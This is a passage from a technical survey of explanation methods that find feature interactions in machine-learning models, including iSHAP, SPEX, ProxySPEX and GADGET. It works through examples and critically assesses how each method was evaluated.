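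Exact cancellation is rare, but a near match is enough for the objective, and with more features there are more partitions that could nearly match by chance. Comparing the partition with v on other feature sets as well, such as {2,6}, would reveal the mismatch.

The Shapley values among the groups are 0.4 for {1,6}, 0.15 for x2, 0.2 for x3 and −0.15 for x4. Apart from the merger of x1 and x6, these are the ordinary Shapley values, as they must be in any model without interactions among three or more features. So x3 still gets 0.2, although the model does not use it.

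The switch interacts with four other features. Because each feature can belong to only one group, a partition can keep all four interactions only by putting all five features together. iSHAP then penalizes all ten pairs in that group, six of which do not interact. Xu and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work.

### How well iSHAP recovers groups

In the main synthetic test, Xu and colleagues built models with known feature groups. They randomly divided 4 to 100 independent features into groups and added up one function per group, either a product of its features or the sine of their weighted sum. For each setting, they explained 100 random predictions and compared the groups found with the true ones. They compared iSHAP with a baseline that selects the feature sets with the largest n-Shapley values, the complete list of interactions from Bordt and von Luxburg. The baseline took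 less than ten minutes per explanation only with ten or fewer features, and iSHAP was more accurate over that range.

Greedy search did almost as well as exact search. The interaction test made both searches faster and more accurate, raising the score for recovering groups by 47% for greedy search and 20% for exact search.

The true groups in these models never overlap, so the correct answer is always a partition of the features, which is what iSHAP searches for. For the switching function, however, the only correct partition puts all five features in one group.

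A second experiment tested whether explanations of two instances can predict the model's output for a mixture of them. It used seven real datasets and five kinds of model, from linear models to neural networks. Xu and colleagues built each mixture by taking each feature at random from one of the two instances, then predicted the model's output by adding up the contributions that the explanations assign to those values. On the Credit dataset, iSHAP reached an R² of about 0.9, while SHAP, n-Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around the instance, reached 0.6 to 0.7.

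However, the design favours larger groups. A mixture that splits one of iSHAP's groups has no defined sum, so the experiment discards it and draws another. If iSHAP put all the features into one group, the only mixtures left would be the two original instances, and its R² would be 1. The 0.9 therefore measures accuracy only for changes that keep each group intact, not for changes to just one member of a group.

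iSHAP's advantage in speed is clearer. The n-Shapley values reached their limit at 16 features, whereas exact iSHAP handled up to 32 within an hour and the greedy version handled hundreds. Xu and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, add a user study suggesting that people find iSHAP more interpretable and trustworthy than its rivals. Such ratings cannot show that the groups are right.

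### A day of bike rentals and a COVID-19 patient

For one day of high predicted bike rentals, the complete decomposition gives non-zero values to 751 of the 1,024 feature sets. SHAP gives few values, but they are odd because winter and humidity raise the prediction while a medium temperature lowers it. iSHAP puts season, humidity and temperature in one group, and weekday and wind speed in another. Xu and colleagues interpret the first group as a dry day that was warm for winter, and the second as a Saturday with little wind.

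Their supplement lists many of the 751 values. The first group makes sense, since the interaction of season and temperature adds 259 rentals and the three-way interaction with humidity adds another 149. The second is less obvious, because the interaction of weekday and wind speed is only 42. Two much larger interactions are between features in different groups. The interaction of month and temperature is −153, and that of "feels-like" temperature and humidity is 151. These nearly cancel, so omitting both barely worsens the objective, much as in the switching function.

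The second case is a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient with hypertension and diabetes. A random forest trained on 1,540 hospital patients correctly predicted that this patient would survive. SHAP attributes a 7.1 percentage point increase in the predicted chance of survival to hypertension, even though hypertension is a known risk factor. iSHAP instead groups age, hypertension and diabetes and assigns them 28.8 points together, of which 10.2 come from their separate effects and 18.6 from their interaction. According to Xu and colleagues, the two conditions generally lower predicted survival, but much less for a 55-year-old than for the older patients who make up most of the data.

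The rival list for this patient has 2,516 values, one for every set of up to four of the 16 features, and took 30 minutes to compute, while greedy iSHAP took less than a second. The three pairwise interactions among age, hypertension and diabetes are all positive and total about 17 points, which supports the grouping. But three of the five largest values also involve race: −9.0 for race with all three features, 7.5 for race with age and hypertension, and 6.5 for race with age and diabetes. iSHAP leaves race on its own with a small effect, so a reader who relies on it to check the model for racial bias would miss these interactions.

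### Groups that hold for the whole function

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) also gives each group of interacting features one value, but it derives the groups differently. Two sets of features interact if, for some pair of inputs x and x′, switching both sets from their values in x′ to their values in x changes the output by something other than the sum of the changes from switching each set alone. Features that interact, directly or through other features, form an inseparable group.

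The groups depend on the function, not the instance, because any two inputs can be used to find them. Under the conditional rule, they also depend on the data, because statistically dependent features are grouped together too. Only a group's value, v(S) at x minus the average or baseline output, is specific to the individual prediction. For x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), with independent features that average zero, the Shapley value gives each feature 1, while Shapley Sets gives 1 to x1 and 2 to the group {2,3}. Separate groups do not interact, so each group's value is also its Shapley value.

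To find the groups, Sivill and Flach adapt an algorithm from numerical optimization. It first tests whether one feature interacts with the others as a set. If so, it splits the others in half and tests each half, and it keeps splitting the halves that interact until it reaches single features. It adds these to the first feature's group, then tests the enlarged group against the remaining features. For d features, the running time grows in proportion to d·log d.

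On the switching function, a correct run puts x1, x2, x3, x4 and x6 into one group at every instance. The group's value here is 0.6, which is exact but explains no more than the prediction itself. Sivill and Flach acknowledge the same weakness for x1·x2·x3. Their groups do not depend on matching one output, so they avoid iSHAP's coincidence, but for the same reason they cannot show that x3 and x4 have no effect when x6 is below zero.

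A run can also miss an interaction. Each test draws two random inputs and reports an interaction if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold. If x6 has the same sign in both inputs, which happens half the time, the switching function is additive across them, and the algorithm would wrongly treat x1 as a separate feature. Sivill and Flach also found that the groups varied a lot with the threshold under the conditional rule.

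In the paper's own synthetic test, the algorithm recovered every group in three functions of seven independent features. Its error was zero, while Shapley values had average errors of 0.34 to 1.14. This is weak evidence against Shapley values, because the test counts the whole group's value as the right answer for each member. For 2·x1·x2 at (1,1), the right answer would be 2 for both features, so Shapley values of 1 and 1 count as errors even though they add up to the correct total.

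### What each feature does in its context

Neither kind of group shows whether a feature is active in a prediction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two effects of each feature to determine this. The standalone effect is the main effect under the marginal rule. The in-context effect is the average drop in the prediction when only feature i is replaced. The method uses these two effects and the effect of the remaining features to assign each feature one of six labels: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. Its default rules give the following labels for the switching function.

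| Feature | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Amplified |
| x2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Amplified |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0 | Redundant |
| x4 | −0.3 | 0 | Gated |
| x6 | 0 | 0.2 | Amplified |

The in-context effect is non-zero for exactly the three features that produce this output. The labels are less reliable. The switch turns off both x3 and x4, so both should be labeled "gated", which means the context blocks the feature's effect. But x3 is labeled "redundant", which means the other features already supply its effect. This happens because the rule checks only whether the other features push the output far enough in the same direction, and here they do.

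Oh reports a similar weakness. In tests on known functions, the labels were about 75% accurate at identifying substitution and gating, while interaction values alone could not distinguish the two at all. But the labels do add information. Across eight real datasets, features with almost the same SHAP value had different labels in roughly half of the cases (45% to 57%).

A feature that the model uses can have an in-context effect of zero, because the effect is an average over replacement values. If x1 were 0 at this instance, replacing it would raise the output as often as lower it, so its in-context effect would be zero even though the model still adds x1 to x2.

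## Finding a few strong interactions among many inputs

A 1,000-word film review contains about half a million word pairs and more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets, so nobody can compute a value for every subset. To explain how a language model scored the review, an analyst has to find the interactions that matter without checking all the others.

### Comparing an instance with a baseline

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, made an early attempt with a method called Archipelago. It compares the instance with a baseline that stands for missing content, such as a row of blanks for a sentence or an all-zero image for a photograph. For each pair of features i and j, it computes

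f(both) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither),

where the words in brackets say which of the two features keep their values from the instance. It does this once with all other features at their instance values and once with all of them at the baseline. It then squares the two results, so that opposite signs cannot cancel, and averages them. For p features this takes p² + p + 2 model calls, which is 10,102 for 100 words and about a million for 1,000.

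Archipelago then takes the strongest pairs, merges those that share a feature, and gives each resulting group S the value v(S) − v(∅), with missing features set to their baseline values. Like iSHAP, it reports a group's whole value, not just the interaction. In a sentence containing both "bad" and "awful", the interaction can be positive because the second negative word lowers the score less than the first. Reporting only the interaction would make the pair look favourable, even though the group's value is negative.

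On phrases from film reviews, Archipelago's most extreme scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor values. The comparison favours Archipelago because it scores each phrase by itself, as the raters did.

The pair test covers only two of the 2^(p−2) possible settings of the other features. Tsang and colleagues assume that mixtures of instance and baseline values do not create interactions among more than three features. In a synthetic test, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly for four functions, while competing methods were close to chance on three of them. But the test's designers built those three functions around the two settings that Archipelago checks.

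The choice of baseline can also change the groups. In the instance used earlier for the switching function, x6 = −0.5. If the baseline is all zeros, x6 never crosses its threshold, so Archipelago finds no interactions. It gives 0.4 to x1, 0.2 to x2 and nothing to x3 or x4, which matches the rule the model follows there. If the baseline instead has x6 = 0.5, x6 interacts with all four other features, and Archipelago merges the five into one group with an attribution of 0.6.

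### Words as on-off switches

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that handles around 1,000 inputs, which can be words, sentences or patches of an image. The method either keeps each input or replaces it with a placeholder. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are kept. For a classifier, this is a class's score before it is converted to a probability. For a model that writes text, it measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer.

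As a small example, suppose a sentiment model reads "not very bad". The scores below are invented, with positive numbers for praise.

| Words kept | Score | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| not | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| bad | −4 | −4 | 0.75 |
| not, very | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| not, bad | 1 | 6 | 1.75 |
| very, bad | −6 | −2 | −0.25 |
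| not, very, bad | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

The Möbius coefficients are the components from the inclusion-exclusion formula, with the placeholder as a fixed baseline. They are easy to interpret. "Bad" lowers the score by 4, and adding "very" lowers it by another 2. The interaction of 6 between "not" and "bad" reverses the effect of "bad", and the three-word interaction of 2 cancels the drop caused by "very". The eight coefficients add up to 1, the score of the full phrase.

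SPEX looks for the Fourier coefficients instead. For a set T of words out of n, the coefficient is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) v(S), summed over every set S of kept words.

This is an average of all the scores, with a minus sign wherever an odd number of the words in T remain. For {not, bad}, the scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 are added and the scores −1, −4, −1 and −6 are subtracted, so the coefficient is (2 + 12)/8 = 1.75.

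These terms are the functional ANOVA of v when each switch is independently on or off with equal probability, so the squares of the nonconstant terms add up to the variance of the score over the eight masks. The pair {not, bad} accounts for 56% of this variance, and the three single words together account for 40%.

Either list can be converted into the other:

f_S = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over every set T that contains S.

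For {not, bad}, this gives 4 × (1.75 − 0.25) = 6. Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients because they are less sensitive to noise. If each of the eight scores were off by up to 0.1, the three-word Fourier coefficient would be off by at most 0.1, but the Möbius coefficient could be off by as much as 0.8.

### What replaces a missing word

Every number in the table depends on the placeholder. Suppose the model treats it as slightly negative and lowers the score by 1 each time it appears. The full phrase would still score 1 because it contains no placeholders. But the main effect of "very" would rise from 0 to 1, that of "not" from −1 to 0, and that of "bad" from −4 to −3. The interactions would not change in this case, but they would if the effect of one placeholder depended on the words around it.

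For text, Kang and colleagues used a token that stands for an unknown word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defends a dedicated mask token, arguing that it removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that whether this works depends on how the model was trained. Models trained to fill in masked words learn to treat the mask as missing information. Most chat models are instead trained to predict the next word and have no such token, so the defence is weak for them.

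The choice of placeholder can matter a great deal. *OmniTrace* (2026) hid one random passage of a text by replacing every token with the same average embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. This cut the probability of each output token to about 18% of its former value (a loss of 1.70 nats per token), whichever passage it hid. Blank tokens cut it only to about 97% (0.03 nats). *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a simple correction to the model's outputs can reduce such distortions. Even with a perfectly neutral placeholder, the decomposition describes how the model responds to texts full of gaps, which are unlike the texts its users write.

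### Recovering large coefficients from few masks

In the example, the constant and the three largest other coefficients reproduce 95% of the variance. Keeping only those four is the same as ignoring "very", so "bad" and "very bad" both score −5 and the other scores stay the same. This simpler scorer can illustrate how SPEX finds coefficients without listing every set.

The first step is to tie the switches of "very" and "bad" together, so that both words are present or both are missing. This leaves four masks, with scores of 0 for no words, −1 for "not", −5 for "very bad" and 1 for the full phrase. Treating the tied words as one switch gives the Fourier coefficients −1.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 1.75. Each is the sum of two coefficients of the original function. The last, for example, is F({not, very}) + F({not, bad}), and we cannot tell from the four scores which of the two sets it comes from.

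Next, we repeat the four queries with the switch for "very" flipped. Any coefficient whose set contains "very" would change sign. The scores stay the same, so 1.75 must belong to {not, bad}.

Three words have only eight combinations, so eight queries are no fewer than testing them all, but the same idea reduces the number of queries needed for 1,000 words. SPEX controls all the words with eight master switches. It links each word to a random selection of these switches and keeps the word if an odd number of them are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 sums of coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient.

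For a 1,000-word input, finding which words a coefficient belongs to by flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 more batches. SPEX instead flips chosen groups of words. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words are in the flipped group, so each batch shows whether that number is odd or even. Error-correcting codes use a few parity checks in the same way to find which bits of a message arrived wrong. SPEX uses a standard one, the BCH code, which needs only 55 flipped groups for 1,000 words.

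With its standard settings, SPEX can identify an interaction if its word count plus the number of misread signs is at most five. It can sometimes exceed this limit by using how clear each sign is. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from every sum that contains it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

The method does this with three random wirings of the master switches. For 1,000 words, it needs 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries, although there are more than eight trillion sets of five words. It is wasteful for very short texts. For 14 inputs, it uses 21,504 queries, although there are only 16,384 possible masks.

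### When few coefficients are not enough

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if many coefficients matter. How many matter depends partly on the type of coefficient. Suppose a model outputs 1 if ten particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. This rule has one non-zero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each 1/1,024 in size. Only about one random mask in a thousand keeps all ten words, so SPEX would almost certainly miss the rule.

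Some theory supports the assumption of sparsity. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that well-trained networks usually have few non-zero Möbius coefficients. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates the conditions for the proof: the network has no interactions of extremely high order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence stays fairly stable on masked inputs. Negation can break the second condition. In the example, the average score falls from 0 with no words to −1.67 with one and −2 with two, then rises to 1 with all three. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an explanation may be sparse without them.

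Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, report that 50 to 150 interactions are typically enough for one prompt. Their method divides the output between AND terms, which need all their words to be present, and OR terms, which need at least one. It chooses the division to keep the list short, so the count is lower than it would be with a fixed type of coefficient.

### How well SPEX reproduces the output

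Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The inputs were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. A small classifier, DistilBERT, scored the reviews, and a Llama model with three billion parameters answered the questions. For each text, they compared the sum of the recovered terms with the model's real output on 10,000 new random masks. The table gives the average R² for SPEX and for Banzhaf values, which assign each input one number and ignore interactions.

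| Dataset | Number of inputs | Coefficients found | R² of SPEX | R² of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly help, but the recovered terms still leave 29% of the variance unexplained for the longest reviews and 45% for the longest DROP passages. When a text is short enough to allow it, fitting all pairs directly is simpler and can do as well. On HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, fitting all pairs reached 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX.

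The scores also provide little information about accuracy on the complete text. A random mask of a 1,000-word review nearly always keeps between 450 and 550 words, so R² measures accuracy on reviews with about half their words missing. An analyst who wants to explain the prediction for the complete review should also check the residual for that review.

Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with the sentences that people marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) observes that people marked a flat list of sentences, which is a poor match for combinations, and that researchers have tried SPEX on only a few datasets.

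A more direct test used a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. In the prompt, pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched", and the question is whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

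A small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the sentence about stretching, which is surprising because that sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. But when Kang and colleagues deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. That increase is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible story would be, although the model still failed most of the time.

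### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries per prompt take a lot of compute on a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using the tendency of a large interaction's subsets to be large too. They took the k largest coefficients and removed one word at a time from each set. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the k largest. In the three-word example with k = 4, the figure is 100%, because {not, bad} appears together with {not}, {bad} and the constant. They measured this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using coefficients that SPEX had recovered, so the evidence may underrepresent interactions that SPEX tends to miss.

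Decision trees suit this pattern because they build interactions one split at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and trains boosted trees to predict its output from the masks. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working from the leaves upwards. At a split on some word, let L be the coefficient of a set of words S in the branch without that word, and R the coefficient of S in the branch with it. The combined tree's coefficient is (L + R)/2 for S and (L − R)/2 for S with the word added.

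For the simpler scorer that ignores "very", a tree could split first on "not" and then on "bad". Without "not", the leaves are 0 and −5, so the constant is −2.5 and the coefficient of "bad" is 2.5. With "not", the leaves are −1 and 1, so the constant is 0 and the coefficient of "bad" is −1. Combining the branches, the coefficient of {not, bad} is (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75, as before.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. For n inputs, they used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries and was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model without interactions. About 200 coefficients were enough. ProxySPEX was only about three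 times faster than SPEX on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because training the trees also takes time.

Boosted trees did poorly without the hierarchy when Butler and colleagues tested them on functions built from ten random five-word interactions and no smaller ones. For a single such interaction, knowing any four of the words does not change the expected output, so a tree that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first four.

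### A successor that corrects the trees

ProxySPEX describes the fitted trees, so it misses whatever they fail to learn about the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* offers a possible remedy in ProxySHAP, a tree-based method that can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to its estimates. This correction is noisy, so for interactions of order k among n inputs, the paper recommends it mainly when n is below 30 or the number of queries is far above n^(k−1). For three-way interactions among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million queries.

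Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and without the correction it ran on more than 1,000 features. Measuring these errors requires knowing the exact interactions, which is usually possible only with at most 25 inputs or a tree-based model. The film-review task has 14 inputs. The results therefore show that ProxySHAP is more accurate than ProxySPEX, but not how accurate it is on a long prompt.

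### One prompt at a time

A coefficient for {not, bad} in one review applies only to those two words in that review. In another review, "not" may apply to a different word, and the pair may not interact. Lou and colleagues found that the orders of the interactions vary from prompt to prompt. They also found that different language models share many interactions on the same prompt, mostly interactions among a few words, but this does not show that a single model uses the same interactions on other prompts.

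Learning what a model does in general therefore requires explaining many prompts and deciding which parts correspond across them. This is easier for tables because a column has the same meaning in every row. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) applies SPEX to large models for tabular data, with 100 to 500 queries, and uses the results to choose which interactions to include in an additive model.

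## Dividing the input space into regions with little interaction

In tabular data, a column has the same meaning in every row, so one explanation can apply to many instances if the model treats them alike. The switching function is an ideal case because it equals x1 + x2 where x6 ≤ 0 and x3 + x4 elsewhere, and neither rule contains an interaction. Splitting the data at x6 = 0 and drawing separate partial dependence plots for the two parts gives plots that are exact for every instance.

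Splitting also changes the decomposition of a single prediction, because the replacement values now come only from instances in the same region. At the instance used earlier, where x6 = −0.5 and the output is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the main effects within the region are 0.4 for x1, 0.2 for x2 and zero for everything else. The Shapley values are the same, so x3, which has no effect in this region, no longer gets 0.2. But the switch also gets zero, because its influence is now in the rule that defines the region. A user therefore has to read that rule as part of the explanation.

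### From clusters of curves to trees

VINE (Britton, 2019) looks for regions by clustering ICE curves with similar slopes, then fits a decision tree to describe the clusters. The clustering uses only the shapes of the curves, so a cluster may not match any simple rule about the features. REPID (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) builds the tree directly, choosing each split so that the centred ICE curves on each side lie as close as possible to that side's average.

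REPID divides the input space separately for each feature of interest, so the regions for the hour of the day may differ from those for temperature. Herbinger and colleagues designed GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, to find one set of regions for several features together.

### How GADGET chooses a split

Let h_j(t, i) be the effect of feature j on instance i when the feature has the value t. For partial dependence, this is the height of the instance's mean-centred ICE curve at t. The loss for a region A at the value t is

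L_j(A, t) = Σ (h_j(t, i) − average of h_j(t, ·) over A)², summed over the instances i in A.

Summing L_j(A, t) over a grid of values t inside the region gives R_j(A), the heterogeneity of feature j. The main effect cancels, as it does in the gap between centred ICE and partial dependence curves, so R_j depends only on interactions.

The analyst chooses which features' effects to make uniform and which features the tree may split on. GADGET tries every candidate feature and threshold. For each split, it adds up R_j across the two resulting parts for all the features whose effects should be uniform, and it keeps the split with the lowest total. It repeats the search inside each part until it reaches a maximum depth, a part has too few instances, or a split improves the total much less than the previous split did.

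For the switching function, the table gives the average squared gap between the centred ICE curves and their regional average, summed over the features and weighted by the size of each region.

| First split | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.667 |
| x1 at 0 | 0.542 |
| x6 at 0.2 | 0.222 |
| x6 at 0 | 0 |

GADGET also works with accumulated local effects (ALE) and SHAP values. An ALE plot divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, measures how much the output changes across each interval for the instances in it, and adds up the average changes. For ALE, GADGET compares the changes between instances. For SHAP values, it fits a smooth curve to the values in a region and measures their distance from the curve.

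The choice of feature-effect method matters when features are correlated. In one simulation, the outcome was x3 plus 3·x1 when x3 was positive, and x3 minus 3·x1 otherwise. With independent features, GADGET made a single split, at x3 = −0.003, which removed 99% of the heterogeneity in a neural network trained on the data. Herbinger and colleagues raised the correlation between x1 and x3 to 0.9 and repeated the experiment 30 times. The first split was on x3 in every run with ALE and in 97% of runs with SHAP values, but in only 70% with partial dependence. ICE curves include the network's outputs for combinations of x1 and x3 that rarely occur, and these outputs can dominate the loss.

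Higher-order interactions are harder to detect with SHAP values, which give each feature only a third of a three-way interaction and a quarter of a four-way one. In a simulation with boosted trees and nested interactions, GADGET made the correct second-level splits in about 90% of runs when it recomputed the SHAP values after each split, and in 10% when it did not. Recomputing them can be slow.

### Testing for interactions first

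A tree allowed to split on any feature will sometimes split on one that does not interact with the others. Herbinger and colleagues therefore suggest a screening procedure called PINT. It shuffles the outcome column, retrains the model, and measures R_j again. After 100 or 200 repetitions, it keeps feature j if the original R_j exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

One test of PINT used the function x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2, where x3 is a noisy copy of x2, and a fourth feature, x4, that has no effect. PINT dropped x3 and x4 and almost always kept x1 and x2. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x3 and occasionally on x4.

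PINT requires the training data and the learning algorithm, which an analyst who can only query the model doesn't have. Herbinger and colleagues stress that PINT is not a formal test in general, since strongly dependent features can raise its error rate above 5%. Like the visual test for ICE plots, PINT may discard interactions that the model learned from noise and still uses.

### GADGET on real data

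COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict its risk categories for 3,373 defendants and applied GADGET to that model. GADGET's tree split first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into the resulting four regions removed 86% of the heterogeneity. On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. Differences in predicted risk by ethnicity and gender were larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. These results describe the support vector machine and may not hold for COMPAS itself.

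For a random forest trained on the bike-sharing data, PINT kept only the hour and the working-day indicator. One split on working days removed 88% of the heterogeneity in their ALE effects. When Herbinger and colleagues added temperature, the tree also split the working days by temperature, which reduced the heterogeneity for the hour by a further 15%. Screening can thus remove a feature that is useful for splitting.

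A spam filter with 57 features was harder to simplify. Herbinger and colleagues reduced the list to 30 features based on their heterogeneity and to 12 using PINT. Splitting the input space into five regions then removed 67% of the heterogeneity for those 12 features.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different problem. Explanation methods give different answers about the same model, and users don't know which to believe. In the bike-sharing data, partial dependence gave the working-day indicator no importance, SHAP ranked it fourth, and permutation importance ranked it second. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling a feature's values changes a model's output or accuracy.

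In the version Laberge and colleagues use, partial dependence measures a feature's main effect, SHAP measures its Shapley value, and permutation importance measures its full effect, so all three agree when the model is additive. Their FD-Trees split the data to reduce either the disagreement between partial dependence and permutation importance or the error of the additive part of the model. They also prove that GADGET's partial dependence loss belongs to the same family of losses.

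Laberge and colleagues also noticed that splitting the input space can reduce disagreement merely by making the effects smaller. All three methods measure effects relative to an average, and the model's output varies less around its average in a small region, so the effects and the differences between methods both shrink. Even trees with random splits reduced the disagreement. To account for this, they compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output, which make the effects as small as possible. Across 60 models trained on six datasets, FD-Trees reduced the disagreement significantly more than either. The ordinary trees produced the smallest effects but not the best agreement, so the gain from FD-Trees cannot come only from smaller effects.

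### GRANITE

GRANITE turns disagreement into a general quantity to minimise. Herbinger and colleagues define it for any two explanations φ and ψ that give each feature a number. With squared differences, the disagreement in a region is

D = E[Σ (φ_i(x) − ψ_i(x))²], summed over the features i,

where the average runs over the instances x in the region. If both explanations replace missing features in the same way, then

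φ_i(x) − ψ_i(x) = Σ (w_φ(S) − w_ψ(S)) · f_S(x), summed over every interaction S that contains i.

The weight w is 0 for the main effect, 1/|S| for the Shapley value and 1 for the full effect. The proof relies on each explanation being a weighted sum of components. The main effect of i has weight 1 in every explanation, so it cancels when one explanation is subtracted from another.

At the earlier instance of the switching function, x3 has one interaction, with value −0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.2 below its main effect and its full effect is 0.4 below. Agreement between the measures at one instance is weak evidence that a feature has no interactions, because interactions can cancel. Whenever x1 + x2 = x3 + x4, the four interactions of x6 sum to zero, and all three measures are zero for x6. Squaring the differences between the measures and averaging them over many instances helps prevent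 such cancellation from hiding interactions. With independent features, the full and main effects agree throughout a region only if it contains no interactions.

For its search, GRANITE builds an N × N table of model outputs for each feature i, where N is the number of instances. The entry in row n and column m is the output when instance n supplies feature i and instance m supplies all other features. The average of row n is the partial dependence at instance n's value of feature i. The average of column m is the expected output for instance m without feature i, and subtracting it from the prediction for m gives the full effect of feature i.

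To evaluate a region, the algorithm averages only over the rows and columns of the instances inside it, so testing another split takes no new queries. By default, it tries about 40 thresholds per feature and leaves at least 20 instances in each region. After growing the tree, it undoes any split whose benefit is smaller than a fixed penalty per region.

The number of model outputs needed to fill the tables grows with the square of the sample size. With ten features, 1,000 instances require 10 million outputs, and all 17,000 rows of the bike-sharing data would require almost 3 billion. Herbinger and colleagues therefore use samples of 1,000 to 2,000 instances to search for regions. On simple artificial models with 30 features, filling the tables for 1,000 instances took less than ten seconds.

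### Results on the bike-sharing data

For boosted trees, GRANITE found three regions by splitting on the working-day indicator and the hour: days off, the early hours of working days, and the rest of working days. The model hardly responds to any feature early on a working day. The other two regions separate the commuting peaks from the afternoon peak on days off. A tree that Laberge and colleagues fitted to a random forest made similar splits, at 6am on working days and 9am on days off.

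The table shows the disagreement remaining at each tree depth as a share of the disagreement without splits. Herbinger and colleagues found the regions on training data, measured the disagreement on test data, and averaged over five runs.

| Explanations compared | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| ICE and partial dependence | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
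| ICE and partial dependence | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Conditional and marginal main effects | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal main effects | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal main effects | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

The impressive results in the top three rows need two qualifications. The comparison has no random-tree baseline, which matters because Laberge and colleagues found that any split tends to reduce disagreement. The measure also squares the gaps, so when 4% of the disagreement remains, the typical gap is still 20% of its original size.

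The bottom three rows concern dependence between features, which GRANITE can reduce instead of interactions. Suppose a model contains x3 + 2·x4, where x3 is −1 or 1 and x4 is normally distributed around x3. Under the conditional rule, the main effect of x4 includes the expected value of x3 given x4. Splitting on x3 makes x3 constant in each region, so the marginal and conditional rules both give x4 a slope of 2. This avoids having to choose between the two rules, at least where a few splits make the features nearly independent. For the bike-sharing model, GRANITE split on hour and temperature.

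Importance computed within regions can miss a feature that was used to define them, such as the working-day indicator. Over the whole dataset, this feature ranks second by marginal permutation importance but has zero conditional importance, because the weekday and the holiday indicator together determine it. Within GRANITE's regions the two measures agree, but both are zero. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters, because the tree splits on it.

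### Interactions that vary smoothly

One split can remove a switch, but splitting never completely removes a smooth interaction. For x1·x2, with both features independent and uniform on [−1, 1], splitting at x1 = 0 halves the typical gap between the ICE and partial dependence curves, because the slope in x2 now varies over half the range within each region. Each further round of splits halves the gap again, so four regions leave a quarter of it, and reducing it to 1% takes about 100 regions for this single pair of features.

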